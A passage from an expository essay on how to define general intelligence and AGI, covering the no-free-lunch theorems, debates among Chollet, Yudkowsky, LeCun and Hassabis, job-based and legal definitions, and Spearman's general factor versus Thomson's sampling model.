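| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A deterministic predictor has one fixed guess for each of the seven possible histories, so there are 128 different predictors. They all average 1.5 correct guesses, because after any history half of the possible sequences continue with 0 and half with 1, which makes each guess right half the time.

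The tie disappears if some sequences are more likely than others. Suppose 000 and 111 each have a probability of 0.4, and the other six share the remaining 0.2 equally. The predictor that repeats the last bit then averages 2.23 correct guesses, the one that guesses the opposite of the last bit drops to 0.77, and the one that always guesses 0 still averages 1.5.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) explains an algorithm's performance by how well it is "aligned" with the distribution of problems it meets. Wolpert uses the equal distribution over problems as a mathematical tool, not as a description of the world. One of its uses is to show that there is no justification for expecting any algorithm to perform well without some assumption about which problems are likely.

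### Chollet's argument

In a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet used the theorem against the idea that an AI with general problem-solving ability could improve itself until it far surpassed humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted and answered the essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The argument has four steps, of which Chollet leaves the second unstated:

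1. No problem-solving algorithm beats chance across all possible problems.
2. A general intelligence would have to beat chance across all possible problems.
3. Intelligence is a problem-solving algorithm.
4. Therefore no intelligence is general, and we can understand each one only in relation to a specific problem.

Chollet also appeals to observation, arguing that programs that play Go do nothing else and that the intelligence of octopuses and humans is specialised in being an octopus or a human. Chollet doubts that a new human brain in an octopus's body would learn to use its eight limbs or survive for more than a few days.

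Step 1 is correct if all problems count equally. Step 2 is much weaker, because it sets a standard that the usual definitions do not. Legg and Hutter, for example, ask only for success in "a wide range of environments". Step 4 also goes beyond the theorem, under which an algorithm's performance depends on a distribution of problems, which can cover many problems rather than a specific one.

### Yudkowsky's reply

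Yudkowsky's main reply is that the real world is highly regular, so an average over all possible problems is largely irrelevant to it. Nearly all possible problems are noise, just as nearly all long strings have no short description. Someone who thought all sequences of coin tosses equally likely would still give tails an even chance after a thousand heads in a row. People do learn from such evidence, and what they learn works far from where they evolved. For example, humans can function on the Moon because physics there follows the same regularities as on Earth.

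Yudkowsky then compares four ways of predicting coin tosses. The simplest always gives heads a probability of 0.73. It is ideal for a coin with that bias but cannot adjust to any other. Laplace's rule starts with no opinion about the bias and learns it. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, the rule gives the next toss this probability of heads:

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}.$$

After four heads and no tails, it still gives tails a chance of 1 in 6. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads a chance of about 2 in 3.

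We can compare the rules by adding up how much each sequence surprises them. If a rule gave the actual result of a toss a probability of $p$, that toss adds $-\log_2 p$ bits to its total, so a lower total is better. These are the totals for 100 tosses:

| Result of 100 tosses | Always 0.5 | Always 0.73 | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 heads, 27 tails | 100 | 84 | 87 |
| 7 heads, 93 tails | 100 | 179 | 41 |
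| 50 heads, 50 tails | 100 | 117 | 103 |

Laplace's rule does only 3 bits worse than the fixed rule on the coin that suits the fixed rule perfectly, and 138 bits better on the coin that rarely lands heads.

A human is even more general than Laplace's rule. The rule ignores the order of the tosses, so its total loss is still 103 bits when 100 tosses alternate perfectly between heads and tails. A person would soon notice the pattern. Someone who treated the first 20 tosses as random, then gave the pattern a 99% chance of continuing at each toss, would have a total loss of about 21 bits. Solomonoff induction, the incomputable method behind AIXI, would also learn patterns too intricate for any person to spot.

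Yudkowsky concludes that the four methods form a rough order of generality because each copes with more of the environments likely to arise in the real world than the one before it, which makes the ordering environment-centred.

The more general methods do perform worse in a world without patterns, but Yudkowsky considers the loss small. Averaged over all possible sequences of 100 tosses, Laplace's rule does about 2 bits worse than always giving heads an even chance. It never does more than about 3 bits worse, and it can do 93 bits better. Wolpert and Macready allow for a similar asymmetry between search algorithms. Two algorithms can have the same average performance over all problems even if one sometimes wins by a wide margin and the other wins more often but narrowly.

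Yudkowsky treats the octopus example as an empirical question. The part of the brain that controls movement might be like the fixed rule, unable to learn a very different body. Or it might be like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted. That rule also starts at 0.73, but if the coin lands heads 7% of the time, its estimate falls to about 0.13 after 1,000 tosses and 0.08 after 10,000. Yudkowsky adds that people could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, as they have learned to drive cars and fly planes.

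### Regularity is not enough

Wolpert and Macready anticipated part of this reply. They agree that real problems are not all equally likely, but deny that this alone justifies any particular algorithm. If we average over all the ways problems could be distributed, all algorithms again have the same average performance. Wolpert (2021) says loosely, in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, that "as many priors" favour one algorithm over another as the reverse. In the example of the eight sequences, if 010 and 101 were the likely ones, the world would be just as regular as before, but the predictor that repeats the last bit would do worse than chance.

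Wolpert's most striking example is cross-validation, in which a scientist tests several methods on data held back for testing and keeps the one that does best. Averaged over all possible worlds, a scientist who keeps the worst method does just as well. Hardly any scientist would switch for that reason, and Wolpert observes that nobody debates the assumption behind cross-validation, although it is very hard to state mathematically.

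This objection doesn't defeat Yudkowsky's reply, because he specifies the kind of regularity he means: patterns that have short descriptions and that continue. No theorem guarantees that they will keep doing so, which is the problem of induction that Wolpert traces back to David Hume. But a definition of intelligence can reasonably rest on the same assumptions about the world that scientists make.

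Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* adds that human intelligence works in the real world, so no such theorem can rule out an intelligence that works at least that well. This is a good answer to anyone who uses the theorem to argue that machines cannot match people. It is less effective against Chollet, who concluded that people are not general either.

### Pragmatic general intelligence

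Since average performance depends on the distribution of problems, a definition of general intelligence can include that distribution explicitly. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, proposed such a measure for people and practical AI systems, which combine some universality with some specialisation. Goertzel restates it in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) as

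$$\Pi(\pi) = \sum_{\mu, g, T} \nu(\mu)\, \gamma(g,\mu)\, \tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\, V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}.$$

Here $V$ is how well policy $\pi$ is expected to achieve goal $g$ in environment $\mu$ over the period $T$. The weight $\nu$ is the probability of the environment, and $\gamma$ is the weight of the goal in that environment. The factor $\tau$ is 1 if the period is a sensible length for judging the goal and 0 otherwise. For the goal of learning the violin, for example, $\tau$ would be 0 for a period of one hour. Goertzel calls the result pragmatic general intelligence.

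Legg and Hutter's simplicity weights are one option for $\nu$, but for a real agent the natural choice is how likely it is to encounter each environment. In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Eddie Monroe remark that people are much smarter in three-dimensional space than they would be in 17 dimensions. That weakness might lower their universal intelligence, but it need not lower their pragmatic general intelligence, because people don't encounter 17-dimensional environments.

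A second version, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, divides each achievement by the computational resources the agent used. This version is not purely environment-centred, since two agents with the same policy can score differently. Because Goertzel counts memory as a resource, a giant lookup table would score close to zero.

Goertzel measures breadth separately, by how evenly an agent's success is spread over different contexts. Suppose four contexts are equally likely and resource use is the same throughout. A specialist achieves 0.9 in one context and nothing in the rest, while a generalist achieves 0.2 in all four. The specialist has the higher pragmatic general intelligence, 0.225 against 0.2, but its breadth, measured as entropy, is 0 bits, and the generalist's is 2 bits. An agent that achieved only 0.01 in each context would also have a breadth of 2 bits, so breadth does not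 measure how capable an agent is.

If $\nu$ describes only what a chess engine will meet, the engine's score is nearly perfect. Comparing the engine with a person requires one distribution for both, which the formula does not supply. Goertzel and Monroe acknowledge a related weakness, that the result depends on who defines the measure of complexity. They suggest that much of intelligence may consist of finding the right language for describing reality, whereas a formula with a fixed measure presupposes that language.

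### LeCun and Hassabis

The argument about generality became a public dispute in December 2025, when Turing Award winner Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he objected that people use the term for human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general only to humans. For example, he said, humans play chess badly compared with machines because the brain is too slow and has too little memory to search many lines of play.

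Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that a general system's architecture can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and AI foundation models as approximations of the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. On chess, he found it amazing that people had invented the game, as well as science and the Boeing 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

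LeCun's chess example shows that humans can reach only a low level of skill in one game. It is weaker evidence about the breadth of human ability, because a person who plays chess worse than a program can still learn Go, carpentry and Portuguese. To show that humans are narrow, LeCun would need to identify many tasks that people cannot learn to a useful level.

Hassabis's claim about computable things has two possible meanings. If it means that people can carry out any computation, it is true in principle, since a patient person with unlimited paper could execute any program by hand. But a laptop with unlimited memory could do the same, and few people would call it generally intelligent for that reason.

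If the claim means that one learning system can learn to predict every computable sequence, it is false, however much time and memory the system has. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by always choosing the bit it does not predict. The predictor gets every bit wrong, yet the sequence is computable because a computer can generate it by running the predictor. A reader describes a similar construction in the comments on *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*. Such sequences are so contrived that they hardly affect what people or machines could learn in practice.

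### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

LeCun developed this position with three co-authors in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., February 2026). They consider two reasons for calling people general. One is that an average educated adult has a wide range of abilities, such as planning, walking and abstract thought. They reply that these abilities seem general only because evolution selected them for survival. The other is that people can specialise in almost anything. Their counterexample is Magnus Carlsen, who shows how far a human can adapt to chess. It is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better than he does, so in their view he is good at chess only by human standards.

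They also doubt Hassabis's claim that brains are approximate Turing machines. Even if it is true, they argue, people's finite memory, time and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. People feel that their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

Goldfeder and colleagues are right about the fraction, but it is a poor measure of generality. There are about $10^{308}$ ways to label every ten-bit string with a 0 or a 1. Nearly all of them are noise, and an agent that fails to learn the noisy ones has not missed any pattern. The share of regular, learnable problems that people can handle would be more relevant, but Goldfeder and colleagues do not estimate it.

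Their case against building general AI also relies on finite resources. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, they argue, each task's share approaches zero. They add that training on several tasks can reduce performance when the tasks conflict, and that AlphaFold made great progress on protein structure by specialising in that one problem. They therefore classify Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible. They consider definitions based on human abilities feasible but inconsistent, because these definitions use "general" for a limited range of abilities.

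The energy argument works only if the tasks get roughly equal shares of energy and have nothing in common. A system could spend half its energy on the most important task, a quarter on the next and so on, and every task would get some. One method can also work for many tasks, as Laplace's rule does for coins of every bias. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that training on several tasks can help when they have a common structure. Legg and Hutter's definition also doesn't require strong performance everywhere. It puts agents on a scale, where their scores can differ even if none comes near the top.

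Goldfeder and colleagues point out that some apparently general models send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters. They take this as evidence for specialisation. But on an environment-centred definition, a system that can both predict protein structures and fold laundry is equally general whether it uses one mechanism or two.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), meaning a system that can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do and can also adapt to useful tasks beyond human reach. They measure SAI by how quickly a system acquires new skills. The system does not need to have every skill already, and different systems may specialise in different things. They consider SAI closest to Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, but they reject both the word "general" and the use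 of humans as the benchmark.

The no-free-lunch theorem applies to learning as well as performance. If all possible tasks count equally, no system acquires new skills better than another on average. SAI avoids this problem by covering only tasks that humans can do or that are useful. That is reasonable, but the same kind of restriction makes other definitions of general intelligence workable. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "useful" undefined, mentioning economic value and social agreement as options. Their proposal still requires great breadth, since a system that could learn to surpass people at everything they do would meet most definitions of AGI based on human abilities.

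### What the theorem rules out

The theorem rules out an agent that beats chance on average when every possible problem counts equally. An agent can still succeed across a broad class of regular environments, and one agent can be more general than another within that class. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* gives the example of an AI that produces brilliant scientific papers in every field every few minutes. The theorem does not exclude such a system, because doing science is very different from guessing a function generated by rolling dice.

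Giving more weight to simpler problems helps much more with prediction than with search. With this weighting, Solomonoff induction eventually learns to predict any computable pattern. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) proves that some search algorithms outperform others when simpler problems are more likely, but that under weak assumptions no computable algorithm does much better than random search. A simple problem can still be hard to search because it may offer no clues about where the solution is. For example, a function that is 0 everywhere except at one point may have a very short description, but the zeros don't indicate where that point is. Successful search therefore also requires helpful clues, such as the gradual slopes that make hill climbing work.

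These results affect environment-centred definitions most directly. An agent-centred definition can avoid the theorem. Under Wang's definition, an agent that adapts as well as its limited knowledge and resources allow is intelligent even in a world of pure noise, where it does no better than chance.

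## Human tasks and jobs as the measure of range

An environment-centred definition needs a limited range of problems, and the most common choice is the tasks people do. These tasks are familiar, and human performance provides a pass mark for each one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both define AGI this way, although OpenAI refers to paid work and Google DeepMind to cognitive tasks.

### Paid work

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI uses the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nilsson's 2005 employment test is an earlier version of the same idea. Nilsson wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with a count of the jobs that machines could do acceptably. Thousands of specialised programs could raise that count as much as one versatile system could, but Nilsson argued against building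 such programs and in favour of a system that people could train for any job.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Shane Legg and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, review nine definitions of AGI, including OpenAI's, in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). They like OpenAI's definition because it ignores the mechanism and because economic value offers a possible unit of measurement. But some abilities associated with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price, even if they help someone run a company well. The definition also seems to require deployment, since work produces economic value only when someone does it. A system could be capable of most jobs and still do none of them because the law forbids it or customers refuse it.

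OpenAI's phrase "outperform humans" does not specify which humans. Morris and colleagues think the threshold is closest to the 99th percentile of skilled adults. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adopts a similar definition but requires only human-level performance or above.

Forecasts depend heavily on such details. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The paper explains that full automation requires deployment as well as capability, but deployment alone seems unlikely to account for a 69-year gap.

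### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues propose a scale with two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level. The scale also has a level 0, below the five levels in the table, for tools without AI, such as calculators.

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
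| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

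A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT wrote short essays at the Competent level but was still at the Emerging level in mathematics and most other tasks, so it counted as Emerging AGI.

One of the framework's six principles is to judge capabilities and not processes, so an AGI does not have to think like a human or be conscious. Morris and colleagues agree with Alan Turing that whether a machine can think is a separate question from what it can do. They consider the second question easier to answer and more important for predicting a system's effects. This focus on capabilities makes the framework environment-centred, and a giant lookup table that did most tasks well enough would qualify as an AGI. Morris and colleagues add that research into the inner workings of neural networks may one day make it practical to measure processes too.

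In "Levels of AGI", physical tasks are optional, but a general system must be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help. Learning is necessary, on this view, because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every possible use. The definition is still not agent-centred, because it treats learning as one more capability to test. Unlike OpenAI's definition, it does not require autonomy. The paper rates autonomy on a separate scale because a developer may choose to keep even a very capable system under close human control.

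The comparison with skilled adults makes the standard higher than it first appears. Morris and colleagues would compare a system's English writing only with that of literate, fluent speakers, and by the same rule its surgical judgement with that of surgeons. Few people reach the median of the relevant experts in more than one or two professions. Almost nobody would be Competent at most of a test made up mainly of professional skills, though many people would be if it consisted of everyday tasks such as reading a map or planning a meal. Whether an ordinary human counts as generally intelligent on this scale therefore depends on the list of tasks.

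Morris and colleagues do not supply that list or say what share of it a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people also fail at some things. They want testers to keep adding new tasks, because nobody could list everything a sufficiently general system can do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their framework, uses human cognitive abilities to determine what to test.

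Their scale also has only two values for generality, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, divide it into six grades:

- G.0: no ability at any task
- G.1: one task, such as a single game
- G.2: a closely related set of tasks, such as board games
- G.3: several domains that call for different cognitive abilities
- G.4: most domains of human cognitive tasks
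- G.5: all human cognitive tasks

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo a G.1, Waymo's self-driving car a G.2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a G.3. The grades help separate a car from a chatbot, but they depend on how one counts domains. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat driving as one bundle of related tasks. Someone who treated route planning, recognising objects and predicting what pedestrians will do as separate domains could give the same car a G.3.

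### Laws and contracts

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models" and does not mention AGI. Under the Act, such a model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", however its provider puts it on the market. This definition is environment-centred, but it neither lists the tasks nor sets human performance as the standard. A recital adds that a model should count as significantly general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the indicator is instead more than $10^{23}$ computing operations in training, together with the ability to generate language, images or video. Regulators use a model's size and training, which are facts about the agent, as evidence of a wide range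 because they are much easier to check than the range itself.

OpenAI and Microsoft made AGI a term in a contract worth billions of dollars. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It defines AGI almost as OpenAI's charter does, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. The main difference is that the charter refers to "systems" and the contract to "a highly autonomous system", which suggests that one system has to do most of the work.

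Lawyers could dispute whether a system meets that definition. The Information reported in 2024 that the companies had agreed on a more concrete test the year before. Under that test, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder noted that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

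Profit is easier to measure than intelligence but a poor guide to generality. A system that only designed drugs might earn $100 billion, while a much more general one might never earn that much if competitors offered equally good systems at low prices. Its expected profit could also fall overnight if a rival cut its price.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI changed the procedure to require an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In February 2026 they said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap, and these payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from this phrase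 that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder reports the same. The announced terms depend on dates and amounts of money, which are much easier to verify than whether AGI has been achieved.

### Two weightings, two rankings

"Most economically valuable work" is ambiguous unless we specify how much each kind of work counts. Two natural options are to weight work by the number of people who do it or by the wages they earn. The table describes an imaginary economy with four kinds of work and two AI systems. Its last two columns show how much of each kind of work each system does better than people.

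| Kind of work | Share of workers | Share of wages | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and programming | 10% | 25% | 90% | 40% |
| Medicine and law | 10% | 25% | 80% | 50% |
| Office work and sales | 40% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Teaching and care | 40% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| **Total, weighted by workers** | | | **49%** | **57%** |
| **Total, weighted by wages** | | | **63.5%** | **53.5%** |

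If we weight jobs by number of workers, system B is ahead and system A does not outperform humans at most work. Both systems outperform humans at most work if we weight by wages instead, and system A is ahead. Both weightings are reasonable and could be calculated from government statistics.

A further complication is that automation can change wages. Suppose system A becomes so widely used that the first two kinds of work each fall from 25% of all wages to 12.5%, while the other two rise proportionally to 45% and 30%. System A's score then drops to about 53% and system B's rises to about 58%, so system A loses its lead because of its own widespread use.

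### The argument that every weighting is arbitrary

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that this problem has no solution. Much like Legg and Hutter, they define general intelligence as using information to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. But they deny that this definition can yield a single scale or a definite threshold, because there is "no non-arbitrary way to taxonomize and weight all these goals and environments".

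Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that however carefully researchers design a Model X to measure intelligence, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different number. In the most careful attempt, researchers would divide cognition into types of task, weight each type, measure a system on all of them and combine the results, perhaps with a formula that gives a low total to any system that fails at something important, however well it does elsewhere. Model X might then give the system an intelligence of 3.56.

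They argue that human level does not solve the problem because it is a "shifting, vague, and arguably unprincipled standard". It shifts because people stop regarding an achievement as proof of intelligence once machines manage it, as happened with chess. It is vague because nobody knows how to weigh a machine's strengths against its weaknesses. A language model can absorb far more text than any person and still make mistakes that few people would make. It is arguably unprincipled because other species would favour other tasks. Humans cannot detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and it would be unfair for a dolphin to judge us by our poor skills in the sea.

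The objection that the standard shifts is the weakest of the three. Skill at chess is good evidence of general ability in a person but not in a program, so it was reasonable to stop treating it as proof once Deep Blue could play well. People changed what they accept as a sign of general intelligence, but the term can keep the same meaning. Job-based standards do shift, however, because jobs and their wages change.

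The charge of vagueness is much stronger, as systems A and B illustrate, but it applies only when each system is better than the other at some tasks. If one system does at least as well as another on every task and better on some, no choice of positive weights can rank it lower. Many other comparisons hold under nearly any sensible weighting, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess machines are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Their argument therefore rules out a precise universal ranking but allows many rough comparisons. The argument also applies to universal intelligence, since Legg and Hutter's simplicity weights are one choice among many.

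### *The Relativity of AGI*

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, presents the dependence on weights as theorems about a particular definition of AGI. Under this definition, an agent can be an AGI only relative to a set of tasks, a task distribution, a performance measure and a budget of resources such as computing power and time. The agent must also satisfy nine conditions. Five concern breadth, learning within a task, transfer between tasks, combining tasks and robustness to small changes. The other four require it to pursue goals autonomously, benefit from tools, judge its own chances of success accurately and obey constraints.

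The breadth condition is the most important one here. If $D$ is the task distribution and $s(\tau)$ is the agent's score on task $\tau$ within its budget, the agent must reach a pass mark $\theta$ on nearly all tasks:

$$P_{\tau \sim D}\big(s(\tau) \ge \theta\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the tolerated failure rate. If it is 5%, the agent must pass at least 95% of the tasks, weighted by how likely they are.

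Majumdar's first theorem is that the same agent can be an AGI under one task distribution and not under another. The proof puts all the weight on one task that the agent does well, then moves it to one that the agent does badly. The argument is valid for breadth, but it does not establish that the agent also meets conditions such as transfer. A distribution with only one task is also an odd setting for a claim about generality. The two weightings of work are a more persuasive example because both cover the whole economy.

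The next theorem is about small changes to the task distribution. Suppose the tolerated failure rate is 5%, and we move 6% of the weight onto a task that the agent fails. The agent can now pass at most 94% of the time, so it is no longer an AGI. According to Majumdar, this means "arbitrarily small" changes can remove AGI status, but the proof requires a change larger than the tolerated failure rate. An agent that passes 99% of the time would still pass about 98% of the time after a shift of 1%, well above the required 95%. A tiny change can remove AGI status only if the agent's failure rate is already close to the limit.

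Majumdar also proves that an agent's lowest average score over all possible distributions equals its score on its worst task, at least when the set of tasks is finite. A system would therefore have to pass every task to count as an AGI under every distribution, which no human could do.

These results assume that AGI is defined relative to a distribution, so they cannot show that every definition must be relative. Under an agent-centred definition, generality might be a feature of the agent that stays the same when the tasks change. For environment-centred definitions, the first theorem is correct but unsurprising, because an average always depends on its weights.

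Majumdar adds that no computer program can correctly certify AGI for every possible agent. Evaluators can still test an agent on a random sample of tasks and estimate how often it succeeds.

### A range chosen for a purpose

A measure can be useful even if other weights would also be reasonable. Statisticians measure inflation with a basket of goods, and inflation is still a meaningful measure even though pensioners and students would need different baskets because they buy different things. A basket is good or bad for a particular purpose, such as adjusting pensions, and the same can be true of a list of tasks.

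*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* defends this approach with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's idea of explication, which means replacing a defective everyday concept with a more exact one that suits a particular purpose. A definition of AGI is then judged by whether it serves the purpose the concept is needed for. In the example of the two systems, weighting by workers suits a labour ministry that wants to know how many people AI might displace, while weighting by wages suits a treasury worried about income tax. The two rankings conflict only if both are meant to measure general intelligence as such.

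Kasirzadeh and Gabriel designed their grades for governance, where a system's breadth helps regulators choose between rules for one field and rules that apply across industries. A narrow system is unlikely to cause problems far outside its own field, so rules for that field may be enough. A general system can spread the same fault across many industries at once, which is a reason for rules that apply to all of them. Regulators can make this choice without knowing the exact weight of each task.

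A stated purpose helps less when people disagree about the purpose or have opposite interests. OpenAI and Microsoft both wanted to settle when Microsoft's rights would end, but OpenAI stood to gain from an early date and Microsoft from a late one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* therefore recommends asking who wrote a definition, who profits from it and who can certify or revise it. By that standard, the 2025 expert panel was an improvement because OpenAI could no longer settle the matter alone.

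### Best performance or reliable performance

Even with an agreed list of tasks and weights, someone has to decide how reliably a system must succeed at a task to count as able to do it. A system that is right 97% of the time and makes its mistakes at random will get five answers in a row right only about 86% of the time. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect even the most capable AI systems to fail sometimes at tasks that seem obvious, and argue that such mistakes do not by themselves disprove general intelligence.

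An average score does not distinguish a system that occasionally fails at any task from one that always fails at certain tasks. Suppose system C has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at each of 100 tasks, while system D always succeeds at 90 of them and always fails at the other ten. Both average 90%. If they have five attempts at each task and one success is enough, C can do practically all 100 tasks and D only 90. If all five attempts must succeed, C manages about 59 tasks and D still manages 90. Which system is broader therefore depends on whether breadth means best performance or reliable performance.

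Morris and colleagues lean towards requiring reliability, arguing that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but is not reliably correct, does not yet perform well enough for its breadth to count. They also distinguish what a system can do in ideal conditions from what its users get. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in theory but think it may be only Competent in practice, because most people cannot write the prompts that produce its best images.

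Reliability is the better standard for definitions based on jobs, because most jobs consist of many steps. If a task has 20 steps and a system gets each one right 97% of the time, it completes the task without a mistake only about 54% of the time. A worker who can notice and correct mistakes does much better, so a fair test has to allow corrections. Best performance matters more when answers are easy to check. A mathematician with a program that verifies proofs needs only one correct proof, even if the system produced 99 wrong ones before it. Best performance also matters more in tests for dangerous abilities, because someone who wants to break into a computer network can keep trying until one attempt works.

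## A general factor and a set of cognitive faculties

Any score based on a list of tasks depends on how much weight each task has. For people, the weights matter less than one might expect, because those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904 and attributed it to a single ability, the general factor or *g*. On this view, people have different amounts of general intelligence, and the range of tasks they can do results from it. Two recent accounts of AGI also start from human psychology but divide general intelligence into ten faculties, such as reasoning and memory.

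### Spearman's model

Suppose a large group of people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and map reading. Spearman's model splits each score into a general part and a part specific to the test:

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j\, g_i + s_{ij}.$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is person $i$'s score on test $j$, $g_i$ is the person's general ability, and $s_{ij}$ is everything else that affects the score. The loading $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test depends on general ability. If scores and general ability are on a standard scale, and the specific parts are unrelated to $g$ and to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings:

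$$r_{jk} = \lambda_j \lambda_k.$$

With loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for map reading, the three correlations between the tests are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. A psychologist can also calculate the loadings from the correlations, without observing $g$ directly. The square of the vocabulary loading is $0.56 \times 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64$, so the loading is 0.8. The model can fit almost any three positive correlations, but with a fourth test it has to produce six correlations from four loadings, so it can fail to fit.

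Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that mental tests correlate positively across many test batteries, populations and cultures. The first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between people, typically accounts for 40–60% of the total variation. Scores on it predict job performance, education and health. When psychologists built separate batteries to measure different abilities, the general factors from those batteries correlated above 0.95. A test that gives more weight to arithmetic will therefore usually rank people in much the same order as one that gives more weight to vocabulary.

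### From correlation to a common cause

A general ability inside each person does not follow from these correlations alone. The inference needs four premises:

1. People's scores on different mental tests correlate positively.
2. The correlations are not an accident of which tests psychologists chose.
3. A single variable that influences every test explains them.
4. That variable is a capacity inside each person.

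Nobody seriously disputes the correlations, though critics such as Robert Sternberg object that the usual tests favour analytical reasoning over creative and practical reasoning, so a wider choice of tests might produce a weaker factor. Most of the argument is about whether the correlations have a single cause and whether that cause is inside the person. Krakauer distinguishes "psychometric *g*", the statistical regularity, from "psychological *g*", a real capacity that produces it. Proposals for that capacity include Spearman's "mental energy", the speed or efficiency of the nervous system, and a network linking the brain's parietal and frontal lobes.

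An agent-centred definition of general intelligence needs psychological *g* rather than psychometric *g*. Psychometric *g* is not quite environment-centred either, because a person's score on it depends on other people's results as well as on the tests.

### Correlation without a general ability

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores can be positively correlated without a general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent abilities, so being good at one doesn't make a person any more likely to be good at another. Each test draws on 50 of them at random, and a person's score is the sum of those 50. Any ability in the first test has an even chance of being in the second, so two tests share 25 abilities on average. Their correlation is the number of abilities they share divided by the 50 each test uses, so it averages 0.5. Nearly all pairs share between 20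 and 30 abilities, which gives a correlation between 0.4 and 0.6.

If ten such tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, their first principal component accounts for 55% of the variation, which is within the range psychologists find in people.

Thomson's explanation can also reproduce the finer pattern. If two tests draw at random on shares $p_j$ and $p_k$ of the abilities, their expected correlation is

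$$r_{jk} = \sqrt{p_j}\,\sqrt{p_k}.$$

This is Spearman's formula with $\sqrt{p}$ in place of the loading. If vocabulary uses 64 of the 100 abilities, arithmetic 49 and map reading 36, the expected correlations are again 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. Adding a fourth test does not help distinguish the models, because both predict the same pattern for any number of tests.

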